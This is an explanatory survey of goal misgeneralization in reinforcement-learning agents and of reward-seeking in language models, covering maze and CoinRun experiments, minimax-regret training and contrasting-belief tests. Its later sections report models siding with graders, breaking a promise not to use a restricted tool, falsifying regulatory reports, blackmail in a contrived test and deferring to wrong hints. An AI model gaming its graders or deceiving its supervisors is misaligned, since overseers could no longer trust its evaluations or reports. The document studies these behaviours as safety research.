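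The second failure is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which a system that was rewarded correctly in training competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations. This can do more harm than a failure of skill. In this world, standing still or moving at random usually earned a reward of 0 or 1, while following the wrong partner earned a large negative reward. Goal misgeneralization also differs from reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a flawed reward, because here the agent scored badly on a correct one.

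To make the distinction between skill and goal precise, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare two explanations of an agent's path τ:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first explanation averages over possible goals R and assumes the agent pursues each one well. The second averages over "devices" d, which are policies that do not optimize anything. The weights η represent how plausible each goal or device is in advance. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more probable under the first explanation than under the second. In a small grid world, a path that led to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, compared with 7% for a path that got stuck.

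This calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that Langosco and colleagues' definition never formally specifies what counts as low reward. Shah and colleagues' definition instead requires the agent to have the skills for the intended goal in the new situation. They count a skill as present if the agent would show it after a little further tuning.

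### Early demonstrations with coins and shields

The best-known demonstrations date from 2022 and used small networks. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right end, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for the coin far more often, and more randomization helped further. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) applies a formal test of intention to both kinds of agent. An agent that intends to get the coin should change its behavior once the coin is guaranteed. The original agent still runs to the end of the level, but the agent trained on varied positions passes the test because it no longer does so when the coin is directly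 in front of it.

In Shah and colleagues' grid world, an agent earned 1 point for each apple and lost 1 for each collision with a monster. It could also pick up shields, which were worth no points but destroyed a monster on contact. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, during which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step test episodes, it often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, and it collected fewer apples as a result. Another agent trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, and behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes. After the monsters were gone, it picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

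The agent with short episodes had enough information to learn the intended goal, since it sometimes received points for apples and never for shields. But a general preference for shields reduced its score very little while monsters were around.

### Levels that distinguish the goals

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turned this observation into a theory of how often training must separate two goals. Let V(π; θ) be the expected return of policy π in level θ under the true goal, where return is total discounted reward. They classify levels as follows:

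- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal.
- A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible return for the true goal.

Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the proxy goal is to reach the top-left corner. A maze with the cheese in that corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest route to the corner is also the shortest route to the cheese. If the cheese is elsewhere, the maze usually distinguishes the goals. But if walls make the cheese unreachable, every policy gets no reward, so training in that maze can't favor either goal.

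Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training and β their share after training. The dangerous case is when α is small and β is large. Real training stops before it reaches the best possible policy, so the theory assumes that training finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy that training could accept pursues the proxy goal optimally and falls more than βC short of the best return after training. Training could accept such a policy because it loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in distinguishing ones, so its average training loss is at most α, and therefore at most ε.

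Suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes, and training stops once the average return is within 2% of the best possible. If finding the cheese is worth 1, a mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.99. This is above the 0.98 needed to stop training, so the mouse keeps the proxy goal. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of mazes after training, the same mouse averages only 0.10.

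Raising the share of distinguishing mazes to 5% would rule out this mouse, because its average would fall to 0.95. It would not rule out a mouse that looks for the cheese in 60% of the distinguishing mazes and runs to the corner in the other 40%, because that mouse would still average 0.98. An agent can therefore learn a mixture of goals that depends on the situation.

The theorem shows that goal misgeneralization is possible but doesn't show that it is likely. Many policies may meet the same standard, and which one training finds depends on the network's inductive bias.

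### Minimax regret

A rare mistake has little effect on an average, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimax regret training instead. An adversary chooses the distribution of levels Λ that gives the agent the most regret, and the agent tries to minimize that regret:

min over π of max over Λ of [ V(π*; Λ) − V(π; Λ) ],

where π* is the best possible policy. An adversary facing the mouse that always runs to the corner would select only mazes with the cheese elsewhere. The mouse's regret would then be 1 instead of 0.01.

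Their second theorem states that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimax solution's also gets within ε of the best return under any distribution of the available levels, including the one it meets after training. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every distribution.

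They also proved the converse, that any policy within ε of the best return on every distribution must be an approximate minimax solution. The guarantee therefore nearly restates the objective, and the practical difficulty is finding such a policy. Staying within 2% of the best return in the worst case is much harder than staying within 2% on average. The guarantee also weakens if the agent cannot see everything relevant. If two levels look the same but require different actions, no policy can have zero regret in both.

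An adversary that minimized the agent's return would not work, because it would choose unsolvable levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such an adversary in the mazes with cheese. In most runs, about 80% of the adversary's stored levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary training levels, and the agents failed to learn even the ordinary task. An unsolvable level has zero regret, so an adversary trained to maximize regret is not rewarded for choosing it.

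### Experiments in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three kinds of maze, each on a 13 × 13 grid. The table's last column shows roughly what share of distinguishing levels an agent needed to learn the intended goal when its training levels were drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed with random sampling |
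|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, so they had kept their skills. In Keys and Chests, for example, they collected many more keys than they needed to open the three chests.

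The researchers compared random sampling with two regret-based methods, a version of prioritized level replay and ACCEL. The regret-based methods usually needed fewer levels that distinguished the goals, because they replayed those levels far more often than the levels occurred in the original distribution. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods worked when only 1% of levels distinguished the goals. ACCEL with exact knowledge of the best possible return worked well in all three mazes at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 1 in 100,000.

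The best possible return on a level is rarely known. In Keys and Chests, the researchers computed it by checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests in each maze. A more practical method estimates regret as the highest return ever achieved on a level minus the agent's current average. Suppose the best possible return on a level is 2.8, the agent averages 1.4, and its highest return so far is 1.5. The estimated regret is then 0.1, although the true regret is 1.4. In Keys and Chests, distinguishing levels have few chests, so agents seldom achieved a high return on them by chance. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than random sampling.

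Neither regret-based method could amplify distinguishing levels it never encountered. The main version of ACCEL could copy such levels with small changes, but its edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese to a random place, agents trained with ACCEL learned the intended goal even when the original distribution contained no distinguishing levels.

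Longer training helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish, random sampling with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped producing goal misgeneralization after 200 million steps. This agrees with the first theorem, since longer training should reduce ε. With rarer distinguishing levels, 1.5 billion steps of random sampling still did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

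The required shares depend partly on how the agent's input represents each object. In Cheese on a Dish, the input marked the dish's position in six layers and the cheese's in only one, which made the dish easier to learn. When the researchers marked the dish in only one layer, all the methods were somewhat robust even with very few distinguishing levels.

### Which variety helps, and what the reward must get right

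The number of training levels is a poor guide to which goal an agent will learn. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the coin experiment in *CoinRun* with 100,000 training levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. Their agent got the coin in 59.1% of the test levels, barely more than the 55.5% achieved by a program that moved or jumped to the right at random. The training levels varied in their obstacles, which teaches an agent to avoid obstacles, but not in the coin's position, the one feature that separates the goal of getting the coin from that of reaching the right-hand end.

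Langosco and colleagues point out that variety that doesn't separate the intended goal from a proxy can even be a precondition for the problem, because it gives an agent skills that it can use to pursue the wrong goal in new levels. Partly separating the two goals may not be enough either. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around one corner of a maze, agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

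The reward must also be correct in the rare levels that separate the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume this, and note that real reward functions may be wrong in those levels. Suppose a designer who has only seen mazes with cheese in the corner writes a program that gives the reward whenever the mouse reaches the corner. The program is correct except in the distinguishing mazes, where the cheese is somewhere else. If a curriculum raised the share of these mazes from 1% to 50%, it would train the mouse on the faulty reward 50 times as often.

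Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without rewards in the new levels. Their algorithm used images from both kinds of level to form two hypotheses about the reward, which corresponded to reaching the end and getting the coin. A person then chose between them by comparing two images. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of test levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two hypotheses, without human help, did so in 65.4%. The algorithm is proprietary and the researchers tested it only on this game, so it is hard to judge how widely the approach applies.

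### Which goal wins when training does not decide

If no training level distinguishes between the goals, which one the agent learns depends on the network's inductive bias and on chance. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it seems to have preferred color over shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze and found that an agent's choice of goal can depend on which colour channel it relies on. The network receives images as separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow appears in both red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line using either channel. On a black background, an agent that relies on the red channel cannot detect a green line, so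 it goes to a yellow gem instead. An agent that relies on the green channel can detect both, and many agents chose the green line. Agents trained identically except for the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the training levels, differed in which object they preferred.

Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Testing just a few agents trained this way would probably miss such a case.

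The order of training matters too. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects with a particular color and shape. Twelve agents were trained on one goal, and the others on two in sequence. Brown and Young then tested each agent on pairs of objects, including some with colors and shapes absent from training. The agents had fairly consistent preferences, although their training levels had contained only one object each. They then fitted a model that gave each object a single score. For 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fit, it correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often.

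Shape usually influenced these preferences more than color. Features of an agent's first goal also kept some of their value after it had trained on a different goal. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features. In the simplest version, training on a goal changes the list of feature values w to

w′ = w + φ (V* − φ·w) / ‖φ‖²,

where φ has a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for every other feature, and V* is the value at which training stops.

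Suppose V* is 4 and all values start at zero. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. A black cross is then already worth 2, so training on black crosses adds only 2 more, split equally between its two features. This raises "cross" to 3 and "black" to 1, while "red" stays at 2, so the agent still prefers red to black. If it had trained only on black crosses, "black" would have reached 2.

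The full model also lets more salient features gain value faster, as texture did in the image-classifier example. When Brown and Young fitted this model only to agents with one training stage, it predicted the preferences of agents with two. This suggests that goal generalization has a regular structure. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order accounts for only a small part of the variation. Brown and Young also trained each agent with a single random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change an agent's preferences.

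### Whether the agents represented the coin or the cheese

An agent might ignore a coin because it never learned to recognize coins, or because it recognizes the coin but does not seek it. Its behavior alone does not always show which explanation is correct.

Langosco and colleagues examined the critic of their CoinRun agent, the part that estimates future reward during training. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, but a coin's presence made no discernible difference. A second part, the actor, chooses the moves. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases, although the critic had given the highest value to positions just before the wall. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different proxy goals from the same training.

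These measurements suggest that the coin had little influence on the critic, but the network may still have represented it. The agent also missed visible coins less often than an agent that could not see them would have, so the coin may have affected its moves somewhat. By contrast, *Understanding RL Vision* describes edits to a CoinRun network that changed which hazards caused it to fail, which is causal evidence that such a network represents hazards.

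Clearer evidence comes from an agent trained to find cheese in the top-right 5 × 5 squares of a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them and often went toward the corner in the others. Three distances, such as the distance from the split to the cheese, predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The agent was more likely to go for nearby cheese, so its goal depended partly on the situation.

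In one layer of the network, 11 of the 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. When Mini and colleagues replaced these channels' activity with activity from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. Activity from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in only 11%. Increasing just one of the layer's 32,768 activations could often send the agent to a chosen part of the maze. Moving the cheese itself steered the agent even more effectively, so other parts of the network probably track the cheese too.

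This agent could represent the cheese, its intended goal, and use that representation to choose its moves, yet it still sometimes ran to the corner. It probably learned to represent the cheese because, in training, the cheese could be on any free square in a 5 × 5 region, so knowing the way to the corner was not enough to find it. The CoinRun agent had no such need because its coin was always in the same place during training. Probing an agent trained with the cheese always on the same square would test this explanation.

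The CoinRun network may have been close to learning a representation of the coin, even if it did not already have one. Armstrong and colleagues' agent improved after only 100,000 steps of further training on the inferred coin reward, compared with 200 million steps of original training for the standard agent. By Shah and colleagues' definition, such quick improvement is a sign that the agent already had much of the skill needed for the intended goal.

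## Predicting the goals of language models trained by reinforcement learning

The proxy goals in the mazes were places and objects. A language model can also learn a proxy goal that concerns its own training. It may reason about its grader, the program or second model that scores its answers, and do whatever it expects the grader to reward. This is called reward-seeking, and it is one form of fitness-seeking, which means pursuing whatever leads training or developers to select a model. Another form would be behaving well in safety tests so that developers release the model.

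*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives a hand-picked example from a version of OpenAI's o3. When a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even ones, the model gave an even number.

Moving the coin exposes an agent that only runs to the right. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding cases like this to training may not discourage reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards earns full reward in every case and gives training nothing to penalize.

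### Why variety could favor reward-seeking

A model can earn high reward without any concept of reward. In the extreme case, it stores a table of good actions for each training environment. A table for one environment is useless in the next, but learning to work out what the grader checks may help in all of them. *Physics of RL*, a blog post from March 2026, formalizes this argument in a small mathematical model.

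The expected reward in one environment is

E[R] = p·g + (1 − p)·l.

Here p is the probability that the model reasons about reward during an attempt, g is the average reward of attempts where it does, and l is the average reward of the others. *Physics of RL* calls g the reward-seeking skill. It calls l the local skill because the ordinary heuristics used in those other attempts may work in only one environment. The skill gap is g − l.

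Each of the three quantities is a sigmoid, σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), of an adjustable number: p = σ(z), g = σ(x) and l = σ(y). Moving these numbers in the direction that raises expected reward gives dynamics of this kind:

dz/dt = α₁ · p(1 − p)(g − l)

dx/dt = α₂ · p · g(1 − g)

dy/dt = α₃ · (1 − p) · l(1 − l)

The learnabilities α set how quickly each quantity can change. Reward-seeking becomes more common while the skill gap is positive, but very slowly if it starts rare. Meanwhile, almost every attempt trains the local skill, which may close the gap before reward-seeking has spread. In a single environment, reward-seeking becomes dominant if the gap is large and lasts long enough, or if the reward-seeking skill improves fast enough to overtake the local one.

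Transfer is the fraction c of an update in one environment that also takes effect in another. With N identical environments, the effective learnability is

α_eff = α(1 + c(N − 1)).

If c is 0.1 and there are 101 environments, a shared strategy gets 11 times the update it would get in one environment, while a local skill with no transfer gets only the update from its own environment. If local skills transferred equally well, all three equations would run 11 times faster but reach the same result. The outcome in this case therefore depends on how much better reward-seeking transfers than its competitors do.

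More environments are also needed when reward-seeking is rarer at the start. While the probability of reward-seeking, p, is small, its growth depends roughly on p times the effective learnability. Suppose 101 environments are just enough when the model starts with reward-seeking in 1% of attempts. At 0.1%, it would need an update 110 times as large as the single-environment update, instead of 11 times, which would take about 1,090 environments. *Physics of RL* plots this critical number against the starting probability on logarithmic scales and finds a nearly straight line. The pattern also held in simulations with up to 10,000 environments of varying similarity and difficulty, as long as reward-seeking helped on average and transferred at least as well as local skills.

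### Assumptions and objections

This model sorts every attempt into one of two kinds and treats reward-seeking as a single quantity. It assumes that transfer adds up linearly, that both kinds of attempt can eventually earn full reward, and that practice at the task itself does not improve attempts that involve reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* describes several of these assumptions as unrealistic and notes that relaxing the last assumption would make reward-seeking easier to reach. Penalties for long reasoning, which the model ignores, would work against reward-seeking.

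One reader of the post wanted its model to include how hard a skill is to learn. If thinking about the grader only helps a system that can already do the task, it may be more effective to keep training the task skill. Another reader argued that the post conflates whether a system plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as something it can influence. For example, a health assistant rewarded for its user's step count could plan to force the user to exercise without ever considering how its reward is computed.

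The most important objection for forecasting is that many general abilities aren't reward-seeking. Arithmetic also transfers across environments, and a motive such as doing what the user asked might too. The transfer argument is a reason to expect varied environments to favor general strategies over narrow ones, much as task diversity did in the regression experiments, but we can't use it to predict which general strategy a model will learn.

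### Starting tendencies

When two motives earn the same reward, the one that is more common at the start has an advantage. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* shows this with a model in which each motive i has a probability πᵢ and a strength θᵢ that changes at the rate

dθᵢ/dt = πᵢ(rᵢ − r̄),

where rᵢ is the motive's average reward and r̄ the average over all motives. Suppose an aligned motive drives 6% of attempts and a misaligned one 4%. Both always succeed, and the remaining 90% of attempts fail. Both motives do better than average by the same amount, 0.9, but the aligned one gets an update of 0.054 and the misaligned one 0.036. The ratio between them keeps growing until the aligned motive dominates. If the starting shares were reversed, the misaligned motive would win. Rewards during training would look identical in the two runs, and only a new situation could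 reveal the difference.

These dynamics are smooth, but real training learns from a limited number of sampled attempts, so early luck can decide which motive wins when they start out equally strong. When the rewards differ, starting tendencies may only delay the result. In another of Geodesic's examples, honest work succeeds on 80% of tasks and cheating on all of them. A model with little initial tendency to cheat first learns to work honestly, but with enough training, the smooth dynamics always lead to cheating. Geodesic stresses that this doesn't prove language models behave the same way. Its simplified model also contains only one task, so it can't show how task variety affects the outcome.

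Some of these starting tendencies come from supervised fine-tuning, and they can be hard to trace. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied traits of a Gemini model, including blackmail in a contrived test and confusion about dates. They attribute both largely to the "teacher" model that wrote the fine-tuning answers. Using a different teacher for some small sets of prompts removed the behaviors, but deleting those prompts did not. A forecaster who only looked for bad examples in the data could easily miss such a cause.

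### Traits that spread without being the target

A trait can become more common in training even if the reward never depends on it. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let s be the amount of some trait in an output, T its average over all outputs, and ω the factor by which one training update changes an output's probability. Then

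ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω · Δs].

The covariance is the selection term, and it is positive if the update favors outputs that have more of the trait. The other term measures changes in a given output's trait score, which can happen when the trait is a pattern of internal activity. This term is zero for traits that researchers can measure from the text alone.

Suppose 20% of a model's outputs mention a grader, and an update multiplies the probability of each output by a factor ω, which is 1.2 for these outputs and 0.95 for all others. The average of ω is 0.2 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 1, because the probabilities still add up to 1. The covariance between ω and mentioning a grader is 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 = 0.04, so the share of outputs that mention one rises from 20% to 24%. The increase is the same whether mentioning the grader caused the higher reward or only accompanied it.

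Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a hint from a user, and it earned reward only for correct answers. The share of hints that were right varied between runs, from 10% to 90%. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in the test by the end of training. The equation closely matched how this behavior changed during training.

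The result shows how a reward for correctness can teach deference to users. However, the Price equation is seriously limited as a forecasting tool because calculating ω requires the updated model. The equation accounts for a change that has already happened, and can't be used to predict which traits will accompany high reward. Selection also can't act on a trait that no output shows. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes a similar point about motives, which the reward can only affect if the model tries them out.

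Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, goes further toward prediction. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. The effect is in the same direction as in *Physics of RL*.

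### Contrasting beliefs about the grader

Researchers could test whether a model seeks reward by stating in the prompt what the grader wants and seeing whether the model complies, but capable models often recognize the test. Højmark and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 recognized it and submitted code in the style that users preferred rather than the style it had read the grader preferred.

They therefore changed what the models had learned about the grader. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, that treat an invented claim as fact, and trained the model on them. One copy of the model learned that the grader prefers a certain coding style and that users prefer the opposite. Another copy learned the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses style f, the gap is

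R(grader prefers f, users prefer not-f) − R(grader prefers not-f, users prefer f).

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The grader and users must want opposite things, because when documents in preliminary experiments described only one party, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model trying to please users could then look like a reward-seeker.

Each copy was trained on about 20 million tokens of documents, with half the documents about each party. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. In other pairs, the documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership or against a fictional European law. To validate the method, the researchers trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the researchers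 could correctly tell from the gaps which party each version had learned to please.

They then applied the test to successive versions of o3 from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, though the increase varied between evaluations. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, which counts against the explanation that later versions had just absorbed the documents better.

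The most striking results came from a test of honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

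| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Percentages near 0 or 100 can change little, so the researchers also compare odds, R/(1 − R). The odds of a broken promise were higher when the documents said that the grader rewards finishing, about twice as high for the early version and about 68 times as high for the late version. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, also describes the effect in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

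This is good evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of variety in training environments, because the versions differ in how much reinforcement learning they had received and in how capable they were, and the study did not vary the number of environments separately. As a side effect, both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general.

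Reward-seeking is also different from reward hacking. A model can learn a habit of skipping difficult tests without representing a grader. But the two seem related. In a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research trained to exploit flawed rewards, the average gap in favor of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. A similar version of Kimi K2.5 changed far less.

The o3 result may not extend to other models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or o3's may have been unusual, but the two models differ in too many ways to tell which.

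### Training that reinforces good behavior

If general strategies transfer well, beneficial ones should too. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI. They generated realistic conversations that call for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness or openness to correction, in 12 domains including health, law and engineering. In one, a director wants to update 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes so that their lights look brighter for a visit. A good answer avoids a risky update of the whole fleet.

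These conversations made up 5% of one model's reinforcement learning data. A comparison model trained with the same amount of computation on ordinary data alone. The model trained on the conversations did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations, covering areas such as deception, reward hacking and health advice, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the gains and three of the losses were statistically significant.

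The transfer across domains is more informative. When Jagadeesh and colleagues restricted the added conversations to health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations outside health, including tests of cheating in code. The model trained with trait data also resisted prompts that pushed it toward harmful behavior but still followed prompts for helpful behavior. It also held up better after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, but the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so the trait data may not be the reason.

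In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their synthetic data were not good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) compared several kinds of training material on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut the model's own misbehavior to about zero in a test of fictional dilemmas. Documents about Claude's constitution, which states how Anthropic wants the model to act and why, also helped, as did stories about well-behaved AIs. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training on reasons and varied material therefore generalized better than training on cases close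 to the test, much as worked reasoning generalized better than bare answers in the card game.

In a December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, however, Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with OpenAI's average gain, since 23 of the 53 evaluations showed no significant improvement. Jagadeesh and colleagues also found that, across OpenAI's models, scores on different alignment evaluations were only weakly correlated, with an average rank correlation of about 0.11.

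More fundamentally, the gains are hard to interpret because alignment evaluations also have graders. A reward-seeking model that works out what those graders look for would score well, and training on beneficial traits could improve its guesses. The transfer from health to other domains would be expected whether the model had become more honest or had learned more about what alignment graders reward. Running the contrasting-belief test on the trait-trained model and its comparison model could help separate these explanations.

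### What a richer world model makes easier

A richer world model may make the intended goal easier to learn, but having a concept isn't enough to make a model act on it. An agent can't pursue cheese that it can't detect, and a language model that already represents honesty should need less training to act on it. The broad effect of adding 5% trait data fits the idea that a richer world model helps. The late version of o3 kept its promise in 91% of runs when it had learned from documents that the grader rewards honesty, so it could evidently recognize what the promise required. Yet it kept its promise in only 13% of runs when it had learned the opposite from documents.

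A richer world model should also make the grader easier to represent, and there is some evidence of this from a model's internals. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which linear probes showed that the model represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit. This difference grew during training. Editing the model's activations against its representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its training reward, so the model was using that representation.

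The two expectations are both plausible and compatible. No study described here varies the quality of a language model's world model while holding its reinforcement learning fixed, so the relative strength of the two expectations is unknown.

The grader's accuracy may determine whether training favors honesty or reward-seeking. If the grader rewards exactly what developers intend, an honest model and a well-informed reward-seeker receive the same reward. Suppose instead that the grader can be fooled on 2% of tasks, and only the reward-seeker is rewarded on those tasks. Its skill gap over the honest model is then 0.02. In the equations above, reward-seeking would initially spread 20 times more slowly than with a gap of 0.4, but it would still spread. Now suppose the reward-seeker also misjudges the grader on 3% of tasks that honest work would have solved. The gap becomes −0.01, and training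 favors honesty. Models should make fewer such misjudgments as they learn more about their graders, so graders would have to become more accurate to keep the advantage from shifting toward reward-seeking.

### What a forecaster would have to measure

A forecast would have to start from the model's tendencies before reinforcement learning, because these can determine which of several equally rewarded motives it learns. Reading the model's written reasoning helps, but probably misses some cases of reward-seeking. In evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30 to 32% of transcripts but ended 39 to 42% with an action aimed at the grader.

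The forecaster would then need to know the average reward that each motive earns in each training environment, and so would need to know how often the grader is wrong. They can estimate transfer by training a model in one environment and checking whether the motive and its accompanying skill become more common in others. They have to estimate transfer for honest motives as well as reward-seeking, because the outcome depends on the difference between them.

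*Physics of RL* proposes measuring these quantities in specially prepared language models, because production runs are too complicated to check each assumption separately. Researchers could raise the starting rate of reward-seeking by supervised fine-tuning, train copies on different numbers of environments, and test whether reward-seeking can become dominant from a lower starting rate when there are more environments. Keeping total computation fixed would separate the effect of more environments from the effect of more training, which the o3 study could not do. Repeating the runs with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

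Even an accurate measurement of reward-seeking would not show how a model will behave when no grader is present, because the goal of pleasing the grader no longer determines what to do. *Physics of RL* suggests, in an author's reply to readers, that a reward-seeking model might then do what a good grader would reward if there were one, and so behave perfectly well. A model that had satisfied graders only to protect some other aim would have no reason to continue. The two models could give the same results in every contrasting-belief test, so a forecaster would also have to observe them in situations where they have learned that nobody is grading.
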